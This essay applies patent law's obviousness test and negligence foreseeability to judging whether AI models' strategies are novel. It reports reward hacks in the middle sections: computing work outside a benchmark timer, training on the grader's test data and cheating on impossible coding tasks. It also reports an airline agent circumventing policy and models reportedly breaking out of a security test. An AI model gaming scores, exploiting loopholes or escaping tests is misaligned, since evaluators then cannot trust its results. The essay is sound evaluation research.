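# Testing AI Outputs for Novelty with Patent Law's Inventive Step Standard

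## What does patent law ask when it asks whether an invention is obvious?

To get a patent, an invention must be new, and it must also go beyond what a competent worker in the field would have come up with from what the public already knew. Europe calls this second requirement inventive step, and the United States calls it non-obviousness. American officials and judges have refused patents on this ground since at least 1850, and in that time they have developed a procedure for deciding, after the fact, whether a result was a routine extension of existing knowledge.

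People who test AI systems face a similar question. A model sometimes reaches its goal by a route that nobody on the testing team had written down, and the team wants to know whether the route is really new or only new to them. Some of these routes are exploits, which use a flaw or loophole in software, rules or a scoring system to get a result its designers did not intend. No published study appears to have applied the whole legal test to an AI exploit. The case for borrowing the test therefore depends on how it works in patent law and how much of it still applies to AI outputs.

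A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for disclosing it. Thomas Jefferson, who sat on the first American patent board, thought the public should bear such monopolies only for things that were worth the trouble. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), Justice Clark described the judges' task as separating inventions that needed the incentive of a patent from those that did not. The obviousness test is therefore essentially an estimate of whether an invention would have come about without a patent.

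### Novelty and inventive step

The test for obviousness compares a patent's claim with the prior art. The claim is the sentence that states exactly what the applicant says is new. The prior art is everything relevant that was available to the public before a fixed date. *Flash of Inspiration* (Perritt, 2026), an article on patents and AI, lists earlier patents, published applications, public disclosures and sales. An inventor's own disclosures can also count, although American law allows a one-year grace period. In the United States, the fixed date is now roughly the date of filing. Before Congress amended the statute in 2011, it was the date of the invention.

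Novelty is easier to assess than inventive step. An examiner takes one earlier source at a time and checks whether it discloses every element of the claim. If a single source does, the claim fails, which lawyers call anticipation. If the elements are all known but spread across several sources, the claim is new, and the examiner moves on to inventive step, asking whether a skilled person would have got from those sources to the invention. As Perritt explains it, an invention is anticipated if somebody else already invented it, and obvious if nobody did but the contribution is trivial.

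One American case from June 2026 involved both comparisons. Google owned two patents on waking a device with a spoken word, and the audio company Sonos challenged them before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the patent office. The Federal Circuit (2026), which hears patent appeals, recounted that the Board found most of the challenged claims anticipated by one earlier patent, Rosenberger, and the rest obvious from Rosenberger combined with a published application by Basye. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *PTAB Invalidation Of Google Hotword Patent Claims Reversed By Federal Circuit* (2026) that Google won on appeal because the Board lacked substantial evidence that an earlier source disclosed the claims at issue. A court can reverse a finding of either kind if the Board was wrong about what one document contains.

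### The American test

In the United States, section 103 of the patent statute, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, bars a patent if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention as a whole obvious despite its differences from the prior art. This applies even if no single source discloses the invention. Because the test covers the invention "as a whole", an examiner may not reject a claim piece by piece.

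Congress wrote this into the statute in 1952, but the idea goes back to *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), a case about doorknobs. The patentee had made them of porcelain or clay where others used wood or metal. The Supreme Court held the patent invalid, since the change took no more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic in the business had. More than a century later, in *Graham*, the Court turned the comparison into a sequence of inquiries, which lawyers usually count as four:

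1. What did the prior art contain?
2. How does the claim differ from it?
3. What level of skill was ordinary in the field?
4. Is there objective evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need or the failure of others?

The answers are findings of fact, and the judge uses them to decide, as a matter of law, whether the invention was obvious. In *Graham*, the invention was a spring clamp that let a plow's shank give way when it struck a rock. The inventor had swapped the positions of the shank and a hinge plate in the design from his own earlier patent, and he argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that anyone who wanted the shank to flex freely would have seen that it should not be confined.

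The worker in the third inquiry is fictional. According to the European Patent Office's *Person skilled in the art*, the skilled person has average knowledge and ability, has had access to all of the prior art, and can carry out routine work and experiments. Where the field calls for it, the skilled person can be a research team. The British patent office's *Manual of Patent Practice* describes somebody who is good at their job but does not think laterally. The US Supreme Court's version is a little more inventive, a person of "ordinary creativity, not an automaton". None of the three has more than ordinary imagination, but the European and British versions differ in what they know. The European skilled person can draw on far more than a real worker could ever read, so the examiner judges only the thinking needed to get from what was known to what is claimed. The British skilled person starts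 with the common general knowledge of the field and, according to the manual, will generally not be aware of individual patents or scientific papers. The examiner brings in particular sources at a later step, when listing how they differ from the claim.

### The pedal

Almost every invention combines things people already knew, and most disputes are about whether a skilled person would have combined them. The leading American case is *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007), which concerns a car pedal. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes it in its collection of judgments.

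In older cars, a cable or other mechanical link ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Computer-controlled throttles became more common during the 1990s, and these need an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Since the 1970s, inventors had also been designing pedals that a driver could slide forward or back. Claim 4 of Steven Engelgau's patent combines the two by putting an electronic sensor on the support of an adjustable pedal. The sensor responds to the pivot on which the pedal turns, which stays in place when the driver adjusts the pedal. Teleflex, which held the rights to the patent, sued its rival KSR for adding an off-the-shelf sensor to an adjustable pedal that KSR had already designed.

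In the prior art, a patent to Asano showed an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot and no sensor. The '936 patent put an electronic sensor on a pivot in the pedal assembly. Smith had explained that the sensor should go on a fixed part of the assembly so that its wires would not chafe. Rixon had made an adjustable pedal with the sensor in the footpad, where the wires did chafe, and Chevrolet had sold trucks with modular sensors fixed beside the pedal. None of these sources had every element of claim 4, so the claim passed the novelty comparison, but it differed from Asano only in having a sensor. The trial court set the level of skill at a degree in mechanical engineering or equivalent experience, plus familiarity with pedal controls. Teleflex's commercial success did not change the result.

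The trial court found the claim obvious, and the appeals court disagreed. It applied a rule called "teaching, suggestion, or motivation", under which a challenger had to show that something would have led a designer to combine the sources. The appeals court read the rule strictly. It reasoned that Asano's design was meant to keep the force on the pedal constant, which was not the problem Engelgau was solving, so a designer would have had no reason to start from Asano.

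In *KSR* the Supreme Court rejected this. Justice Kennedy wrote that familiar things may have obvious uses beyond their main purpose, and that any need known in the field can supply a reason to combine them. A combination of familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if it yields only predictable results. The right question was whether an ordinary pedal designer, looking at all the needs of the field, would have seen a benefit in adding a sensor to Asano's pedal. Carmakers were moving to electronic throttles, so the designer had a strong reason to try. The designer would have learned from the '936 patent to put the sensor on the pedal assembly, and from Smith to put it on a part of the assembly that does not move. The most obvious fixed point from which to read a pedal's position is its pivot, so the Court held claim 4 obvious.

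The Court still looked for a reason to combine known elements, though. A claim is not obvious merely because each of its elements was known somewhere, and Kennedy asked judges to explain why a skilled person would have put them together. As a contrasting case, he cited the battery in *United States v. Adams* (1966), which used water and an unusual pair of electrodes. The literature contained warnings against electrodes of that type, and the battery worked unexpectedly well. Lawyers say that such literature "teaches away" from the invention, and it counts heavily against obviousness.

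*KSR* also revived an argument that the appeals court had ruled out, that a combination was "obvious to try". The argument applies only when there is a design need or market pressure to solve a problem and the field offers a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. A skilled person then has good reason to try the options within reach, and if one succeeds as expected, the success is probably the result of ordinary skill. If the possibilities are unlimited and nothing indicates which are promising, the skilled person has no such reason. American courts treat the expectation of success as a separate requirement. Under the current rule, as Perritt describes it, the challenger must show that a skilled person had both a motivation to combine the sources and a "reasonable expectation of success". The challenger need not show that success was certain, but an unlikely attempt that happened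 to succeed is not obvious merely because somebody could have made it.

The patent office had rejected a broader version of Engelgau's claim as a combination of Smith's sensor mounting with another adjustable pedal, Redding's. It allowed claim 4 because that claim specified a fixed pivot, which Redding's pedal lacked. Asano's pedal had one, but Engelgau had not listed it and the examiner never considered it. The verdict changed when someone produced Asano's patent, so the result for anyone reusing the test can depend on which earlier documents they find.

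Decisions from 2026 show the Federal Circuit applying both halves of the rule. Law360's *Partly Split Federal Circuit Affirms Rejection Of Apple-Initiated IPR* (2026) reports that Apple lost a challenge in March because it had not proved a motivation to combine certain sources or, for another combination, a reasonable likelihood of success. In one of two rulings on Netlist's computer memory patents, *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Netlist, Inc* (2026), decided in February, the challenger objected that the Board had required it to show a motivation to combine earlier work on memory modules. Bloomberg Law's *Micron's Bid Against Netlist Memory Patent Sinks on Appeal* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument and the patent survived.

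The Federal Circuit upheld the Board's finding that two other Netlist patents were obvious. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Obviousness Finding Against Memory Module Patent* (2026) describes how the Board combined an earlier patent publication with an industry standard for memory modules, and added sources on voltage monitoring and backup power. An engineer would have good reason to read an industry standard alongside a patent in the same field, but the court had only to decide whether substantial evidence supported the Board. Even a simple object can be hard to prove obvious. In November the court agreed that Google had not proved claims on hand-held virtual-reality viewers obvious, according to Esfandiari (2026), in *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Findings That Google Failed to Prove VR Viewer*.

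### The European test

European law words the test in nearly the same way but applies it by a different method. Under Article 56 of the European Patent Convention, an invention involves an inventive step if a skilled person would not have found it obvious in view of the "state of the art", the European term for prior art. The European Patent Office and its boards of appeal assess this in a fixed series of stages, called the problem-solution approach, to make decisions more predictable and to keep examiners from reasoning backwards from the invention. The European Patent Office's *Objective assessment of inventive step* describes the stages.

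The examiner first picks the closest prior art, a single source that the European Patent Office's *Determination of the closest prior art* describes as the most promising starting point for a development leading to the invention. It should have a similar purpose to the invention, or at least come from the same or a closely related field. Next the examiner lists the features that distinguish the claim from this source and works out their technical effect. The examiner uses that effect to formulate the "objective technical problem", as the European Patent Office's *Formulation of the objective technical problem* explains. The problem is objective because the examiner derives it from the comparison, regardless of what the inventor was trying to do. The case law in the European Patent Office's *The technical problem* requires the problem to be worded as specifically as possible without pointing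 to the solution.

In the last stage, the examiner asks whether the prior art as a whole would have prompted the skilled person, facing that problem, to change the closest prior art into something the claim covers. Under the European Patent Office's *could-would approach*, the invention is obvious only if the skilled person would have made the change, not merely if they could have, because something in the prior art gave them a reason to expect an improvement or advantage. This prompting may be implicit. A solution that takes several steps is still obvious if the problem leads the skilled person through them one at a time and each step is obvious when they reach it.

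The facts of the pedal case can illustrate the European method, though this analysis is not a ruling. If Asano's adjustable pedal is the closest prior art, the distinguishing feature is an electronic sensor on the support that responds to the fixed pivot. With this feature, a computer gets the pedal's position from a sensor that does not move when the driver adjusts the pedal. The problem could fairly be stated as how to make Asano's pedal work reliably with a computer-controlled throttle. Stating it as "how to mount a sensor at the fixed pivot" would be unfair because that wording contains the answer.

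A designer could have put the sensor in several places, including the footpad, as Rixon did. The claim fails in Europe too, because the '936 patent and the Smith patent together gave reasons why the designer would have chosen the fixed pivot. Suppose instead that the Smith patent did not exist, that nobody had noticed the chafing wires, and that every known pedal carried its sensor in the footpad. The designer could have mounted a sensor on the pivot just as easily, but the European examiner would have had much less evidence that anyone would have done it.

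In a British case described in the *Manual of Patent Practice*, the invention used a known electromagnetic survey technique to find out whether a suspected reservoir under the sea held oil or gas. A team with both an exploration geophysicist and a specialist in the technique had all the skills to do it. But Jacob, again the judge, first asked whether either of them would have thought of bringing in the other. If neither would have, the invention was not obvious, however easy the joint work would then have been. *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach*, in epi Information, relies on the same distinction between could and would to argue that a solution is not proven obvious just because a language model could have generated it.

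The American and European tests differ less in substance than in wording. The American test comes closest to relying on what someone could have done when it treats an invention as "obvious to try", but even then the pressure to solve the problem and the short list of options give a reason why someone would have done it. The European method is stricter about where the reasoning starts. In *KSR*, the Court was willing to start from either Asano or Rixon and to consider every need of the field at once, which is flexible but leaves more to the judge's discretion.

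### The result and not the mind

Under the second sentence of Section 103, patentability "shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was ...". This is the main reason the test attracts people who study AI. According to an official note in the U.S. Code, it makes no difference whether the invention came from long toil and experiment or from a flash of genius.

Congress was responding to *Cuno Corp. v. Automatic Devices Corp.* (1941), in which the Supreme Court had written that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". Some writers and lower courts read this as a requirement about the inventor's state of mind. In *Graham* the Court concluded that Congress had meant to abolish any such test. It added that the phrase had only been rhetoric and that the flash had to be visible in the device. A board of appeal of the European Patent Office likewise held, in a decision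 on steel refining, that the inventor's subjective achievement is not relevant. The *Manual of Patent Practice* tells British examiners to ask what was obvious to a skilled person, regardless of what was obvious to the inventor.

Because the test ignores how an invention was made, an evaluator does not have to decide whether an AI model understood what it was doing, was creative, or stumbled on the strategy after ten thousand blind attempts. Nobody knows how to answer those questions well. The evaluator only has to state precisely what the model did and compare that with what was public at a given date. The drawback is that the test does not distinguish luck from skill, so a finding that a strategy was non-obvious is weak evidence that the model could find another one.

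Perritt would again give the flash of insight a larger role. Perritt argues that inventions from sudden insight will stay non-obvious even if the skilled person has AI tools, because machines can imitate methodical experiment but cannot have such flashes. But Section 103 does not support grading inventions by their origin. A sudden insight may well lead to results that are harder to predict from the prior art, and their unpredictability then counts toward non-obviousness. Unpredictability counts in the same way for a machine's result, which an examiner can compare with the prior art without first deciding what machines cannot do.

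The comparison matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping to make weapons. Designers build the tasks, scoring rules and monitoring around the routes to success they can think of. A model that takes a different route may earn a score that doesn't mean what the designers intended, or may show an ability they weren't looking for. It may also get past a safeguard that blocks only the known routes.

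## Unexpected to whom?

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test that the model had failed in an unusual way. The test was the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which a model acts as a customer service worker and must follow a written company policy while handling bookings for a simulated customer. In some tasks, the customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy prohibits this, so the answer key gave credit only for a refusal.

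The model found two ways to help anyway. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a release), it sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this did not count as a modification. At other times it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights, with the option of downgrading the ticket afterwards. This was possible because a basic economy passenger may not change flights but may pay to move to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. Every step complied with the letter of the policy. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the benchmark scored the upgrade route as a failure because the model's way of helping was "unanticipated".

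A strategy is unanticipated if the developers or evaluators had not written it down or planned for it before the model used it. This is unrelated to anticipation in the patent sense. Whether the strategy was obvious is a separate question that depends on what a skilled person would have come up with from public knowledge, regardless of what the people at Sierra had in mind.

The upgrade trick would probably fail the inventive-step test, although no examiner has ruled on it. If the airline's policy is part of the prior art, then the prior art contains both of the rules that the model combined, and the customer's request supplies a reason to combine them. A service worker can change a booking in only a fairly small number of ways, so anyone determined to help could consider them all and predict each result from the rules. In the terms of *KSR*, the combination was obvious to try. The best counter-argument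 uses the European distinction between what a skilled person could have done and what they would have done. An airline clerk could easily have found this route but might not have taken it, since the clerk works for the airline and understands the rule's purpose, whereas a travel agent working for the passenger would have had every reason to take it.

### Four baselines

Anyone who calls a strategy new is comparing it with something. For an AI model's strategy there are at least four baselines:

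1. The developers' written expectations, meaning the answer key, scoring rules, test plan and list of threats as they stood before the test.
2. The public record, which is what patent law calls the prior art.
3. The skilled person, or what a competent worker would have got to from the public record.
4. The model's usual output, meaning what this model and earlier ones ordinarily do on the same task.

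The developers' expectations are the easiest to check, provided somebody wrote them down in advance. But they are a poor guide to anything beyond the test, because answer keys are short and sometimes wrong. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on the original version of the airline test reports known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. On the newer version, two Claude models looked equally good until Anthropic corrected a number of faults, including the loopholes. Claude Opus 4.5's score then rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70% to 77.4%. Anthropic does not say how much of the difference came from the loopholes, but because of them it advises against using the airline section to compare models.

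The public record and the skilled person come from patent law. The model's usual output has no counterpart there, because whether an invention was out of character for the inventor is irrelevant in patent law. People who test AI care a good deal whether an output is out of character for the model, and they sometimes call such output "novel". In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported two "novel reward hacks", a reward hack being a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. One task was to speed up the training of a language model, with a timer running on part of the program. The model moved the real work into a function that ran outside the timer, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In a forecasting task, the model found the test data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them.

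Anthropic used "novel" to mean that nobody had observed these hacks before in these evaluations. Neither trick is new to the field. Programmers have long known how to improve a benchmark result by doing the work outside the timed section, and students of machine learning learn early not to train on the test data. *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne's summary of the system card, calls the second trick "textbook". But it also describes the two hacks as behaviour "not observed in any previous model", a much broader claim than Anthropic's, which covered only earlier runs of a few tests.

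### New to its maker or new in history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden draws a related distinction between two kinds of human creativity. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if it is also new to history, as far as anyone knows. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to somebody knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Boden would hesitate to say so only if an adult had been steering the conversation that way and had supplied some of the pieces. An evaluator whose prompt hints at a loophole steers the model in much the same way.

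The public record is the baseline for historical newness. Newness to the maker is harder to establish for a model than for a child, because it depends on what was in the training data, and the model's usual output is only rough evidence of that. A trick that is common on the internet and in the training data can still surprise a developer who reads the transcript. That surprise fits neither of Boden's categories, because the developer did not come up with the idea.

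Boden also gives three reasons an idea can surprise people. It may have been unlikely, it may fit a familiar way of thinking in which nobody had noticed it, or it may have seemed impossible until somebody had it. Boden compares the second kind to a small road that a driver turns onto and that was on the map all along. The airline loophole was this kind of idea, and so are most exploits, because the rules or the code permitted the move before any model made it. Such an exploit may or may not have been obvious, since an expert might have found some of them as a matter of routine and never found others.

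### Riding the box

An older case shows how hard that can be to judge. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place. The hiders scored a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The researchers gave no reward for touching the objects, but they did take ten points from any agent that strayed too far outside the play area, to prevent one unwanted strategy.

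After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use a ramp to jump into them. The hiders then took only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers believed this would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, nothing so far had surprised them.

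By 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent could move itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, and if it was gripping the box underneath it, the box moved too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the project, says the researchers had not known their environment supported some of these strategies.

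Box surfing, as the researchers called it, earned the seekers points like any other success, because scoring depended only on who could see whom. An unanticipated strategy lost the airline agent marks but earned the seekers points, and Anthropic threw out the trials in which Claude Mythos Preview had cheated. It is therefore impossible to tell from a score alone whether a model did something its designers had not planned for.

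It is harder to say whether a skilled person would have found box surfing obvious. The researchers observed that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways, so a skilled person would have had good reason to expect some trick of this kind. But they would not necessarily have expected this one, because a physics engine allows an enormous number of odd combinations, far more than the short list of options that made something obvious to try in *KSR*. The people who wrote the game's rules also missed it, though nothing suggests that they were looking for it. Somebody whose job was to break the game might have read the code for movement and gripping and combined them in an afternoon.

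The 380 million games are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how long the learning algorithm took. The same algorithm needed 25 million games to start hiding behind boxes, an idea that would occur to any child. Box surfing was probably not obvious, but the case is arguable.

### Where the cases fall

The table sorts four cases by whether the developers had planned for the strategy (rows) and whether a skilled person would have found it obvious (columns). The developers' statements support the row placements. The column placements are illustrative, since no patent office or court has considered any of these cases.

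| | Probably obvious | Probably not obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had planned for it | Claude Mythos Preview cheats on coding problems that it cannot solve honestly (2026) | GPT-6 Astra finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems (2026) |
| Developers had not planned for it | Claude Opus 4.5 upgrades a ticket in order to change its flights (2025) | Hide-and-seek agents ride a box to the shelter (2019) |

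Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview some coding problems that had no honest solution, to see how often it would cheat. According to hugobowne's summary, it cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Developers who set such problems, or who plant loopholes in a benchmark, expect some cheating and record how much occurs. A programmer who had to pass an impossible test would also think of cheating first, so the result was neither unexpected nor inventive.

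GPT-6 Astra belongs in the top right. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring and handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra met it. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had defined this class of behaviour and was testing for it, though nobody there could have listed the flaws beforehand. The company responded by strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions.

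A previously unknown flaw may still be obvious. Plenty of software contains mistakes that any competent tester would spot on reading it, but nobody has. The word "well-protected" is the main evidence of non-obviousness here, since it implies that skilled people had already looked. A clearer single example of a non-obvious finding is the attack that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review.

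Claude Mythos Preview's two "novel" hacks are difficult to place in either row. Anthropic had planned for cheating in general, since its software already checked every transcript for it, but had not planned for a model that would move its work outside the timer. Almost any strategy can count as expected or surprising, depending on how broadly it is described. Patent law limits this problem by requiring an exactly worded claim. Evaluators would need to fix their expectations just as precisely before the test, or else anyone could argue afterwards that a strategy had or had not been expected.

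A developer's surprise is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do. The developer may only have left a well-known trick off the list, as in the airline case, and can fix that with a better list. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification. A search for surprises would also miss many of the strongest results. A model that breaks a well-studied system during a hacking test has done what the testers were looking for, but the result may still be far beyond what a skilled person would have managed.

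Surprise is still useful because it shows developers that they misunderstood something about the model. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI models broke out of a security test in July 2026 and attacked a real company, a kind of event that researchers had worried about for years. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that alignment failures would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Developers evidently knew about this kind of behaviour in advance without knowing how likely it was.

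### Foreseeability

In negligence law, a defendant is generally liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen at the time. Like inventive step, this test relies on a fictional person and a fixed date, and what the defendant actually foresaw does not settle it. But judges use it to decide whether someone should have taken precautions, so they also weigh how likely the harm was, how serious it would have been and what it would have cost to prevent.

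The law does not usually require anyone to foresee exactly how harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid. The known danger was a splash, but instead the heat set off a chemical change in the cover and the liquid erupted. The Court of Appeal ruled against the injured worker. The two results are hard to reconcile except by how broadly the judges described the harm, and the same question of breadth makes the rows of the table hard to apply.

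The European Union's AI Act applies the idea to AI in its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission's *Article 3* page describes this as use of a system outside its intended purpose that one could reasonably foresee from how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems, including AI systems. The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as obliging providers to anticipate such misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists the phrase among core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

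The definition doesn't fit the airline case well. An airline that deployed Claude Opus 4.5 to serve its customers would be using it for its intended purpose, and a customer who asks to change a flight isn't misusing anything. The model found the loophole during ordinary work. The definition would fit better if a passenger had read about the trick and talked the model into it, or if the customer were an AI system that kept pressing for a way round the rules.

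The same article of the Act uses the other baseline when it defines a "substantial modification" as, among other things, a change to a system already on the market that was "not foreseen or planned" in the provider's initial assessment. A regulator applying that phrase would start from what the provider's assessment covered, whereas the definition of misuse depends on what somebody in the provider's place could reasonably have foreseen.

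Foreseeability is the more suitable of the two legal standards for a developer deciding which tests to run and which safeguards to build, because the developer needs to cover kinds of harm and can't list every route to them. Inventive step is narrower and applies to one particular strategy. It is more suitable when the developer wants to know how capable the model is, or whether it adds anything to what an attacker could already do.

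If an exploit was obvious to a skilled person, the developer could usually have foreseen it, so a finding of obviousness usually counts against the developer. A finding of non-obviousness does little to excuse the developer, because the exploit may still be of a foreseeable kind. The Post Office, for example, was liable for the boy's burns even though nobody could have predicted the explosion.

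## How can one tell whether a model's result was already known?

A patent examiner checks whether an invention has already been disclosed before asking whether a skilled person would have found it obvious. People who test AI models need to do the same search, because a model that repeats a published trick has shown much less than one that worked the trick out. Comparing a result with an earlier source is fairly easy. Finding the right source is harder, and so is deciding exactly what the model is supposed to have been the first to do.

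### One source with every element

To test novelty, an examiner splits the claim into elements and compares them with one earlier source at a time. Claim 4 in the pedal case has four elements: an adjustable pedal assembly, a support for it, a fixed pivot, and an electronic sensor on the support that responds to the pivot. Asano's patent lacked only the sensor. A single source would have defeated the claim for lack of novelty only if it contained all four elements, arranged as in the claim.

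Yordy (2021) notes in *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* that even film scenes and the Bible can count as prior art. The source must also be "enabling", meaning that a skilled person could learn from it how to make the invention. If a hacker announces a break-in to a certain phone but gives no details, the announcement does not disclose the method.

A source can count as prior art even if nobody has noticed what it contains. Some organisations use software to publish millions of lines of text, hoping that some of it will describe inventions and stop others from patenting them. Yordy objects that the public learns nothing from a description that no one has recognised as an invention. He wants courts to stop presuming that such texts are enabling, and to count a text against a later inventor only if somebody had conceived the invention. Evaluators may need a similar rule as machine-written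 text accumulates on the web, because an exploit published on a page that nobody has read is not yet known.

### How the wording decides the answer

The timer trick from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview can serve as an example. An examiner might write the claim as a method with five elements:

1. A task scores a program by its running time.
2. The timer covers only part of the program.
3. The model moves the real work into a function that runs outside the timer.
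4. The timed part looks up the stored result.
5. The work is the training of a language model.

Suppose the search finds an old forum post by a programmer who won a sorting contest by sorting the numbers before the clock started and reading out the answer afterwards. The post has the first four elements of the claim but not the fifth, so the claim is new only if it includes the fifth. Someone could change this answer by rewording the claim. If the claim also gave the name of the function, no earlier text would match it. If it covered any way of getting a high score without doing the work, copying out the answers at school would already match it.

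Patent examiners treat a broad claim as already known if an earlier source describes one specific example of it, so a claim to timer tricks in general would not be new after the sorting post. A general statement usually doesn't make a specific case known, so the five-element method would still be new even if a safety researcher had written that models will find ways to fool timers.

Patent applicants have a reason not to word their claims too narrowly. A claim limited to one function name would be easy to get but worthless, because a competitor could avoid it by changing the name. An AI company that describes a result as new loses nothing by defining it narrowly, and readers tend to remember a broader version. A sensible rule would be for evaluators to include in the claim only the elements the trick needs to work. This would remove the fifth element, since the trick works for any slow computation.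 Even with that element, the claim would probably fail later for obviousness.

### Research proposals with hidden sources

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran something close to a novelty search on AI-written research. They asked 13 experts in language processing to check 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of these for the study, as research proposals on twelve topics. The rest were showcase examples from earlier work: four proposals from a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source, using only papers available by April 2024, the model's training cutoff.

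The experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers part for part, 4 if a significant portion came from two or three papers, and 1 if it was completely original. For scores of 4 and 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Those authors confirmed seven 5s and five 4s, or 24% of the documents. Including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach any author, the figure was 36%. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

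A score of 5 is close to what patent law calls anticipation, although the rubric allows two sources instead of one. A score of 4 describes the kind of combination that an examiner would assess for inventive step.

One of the Si proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", scored 5. It described a way to estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are, and every part of it had a counterpart in a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. Its "resonance graph", for instance, was what Lin's paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix. Lin and the co-authors agreed that the proposal matched their paper. The reviewers in Si's study missed the match, and on average they rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones. They were scoring novelty and feasibility, and nobody had told them to look for a source. Unfamiliar terms can easily make a known idea look new when nobody compares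 it with earlier work element by element.

People who expect plagiarism are more likely to see it, and in four cases the source paper's authors lowered a score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also did not have human-written proposals checked in the same way, so it is unclear whether 24% is high for the field. But the experts had limited time and may well have missed sources. Software also struggled with the search. Language models recognised about 89% of deliberately plagiarised proposals when given the source, and between 51% and 69% when they had to find it.

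### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions in his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. GPT-5 found published papers that solved ten of the problems "listed as open". Mark Sellke of OpenAI reported the ten in October 2025, along with partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil's post has since disappeared. According to The Decoder, Bloom explained that "open" on his site only meant that he did not personally know of a solution.

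Sellke and Weil described the same ten results, but only Sellke's wording was accurate. The model had done a useful literature search. The work had begun the same way, when a colleague of Sellke's asked ChatGPT about a problem and received a reference.

The mathematician Terence Tao then started a public page to record what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. Scientific American reported that, by this record, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly by finding existing literature. Models were also producing their own proofs, but these often turned out to be already known. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary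 Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Ten days later the pair had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Tao called it a milestone and noted that in most of the previous cases, somebody had later found a solution in the literature. The solution to 728 passes the novelty comparison, but it would be harder to show that it wasn't obvious, because similar results with similar proofs already existed.

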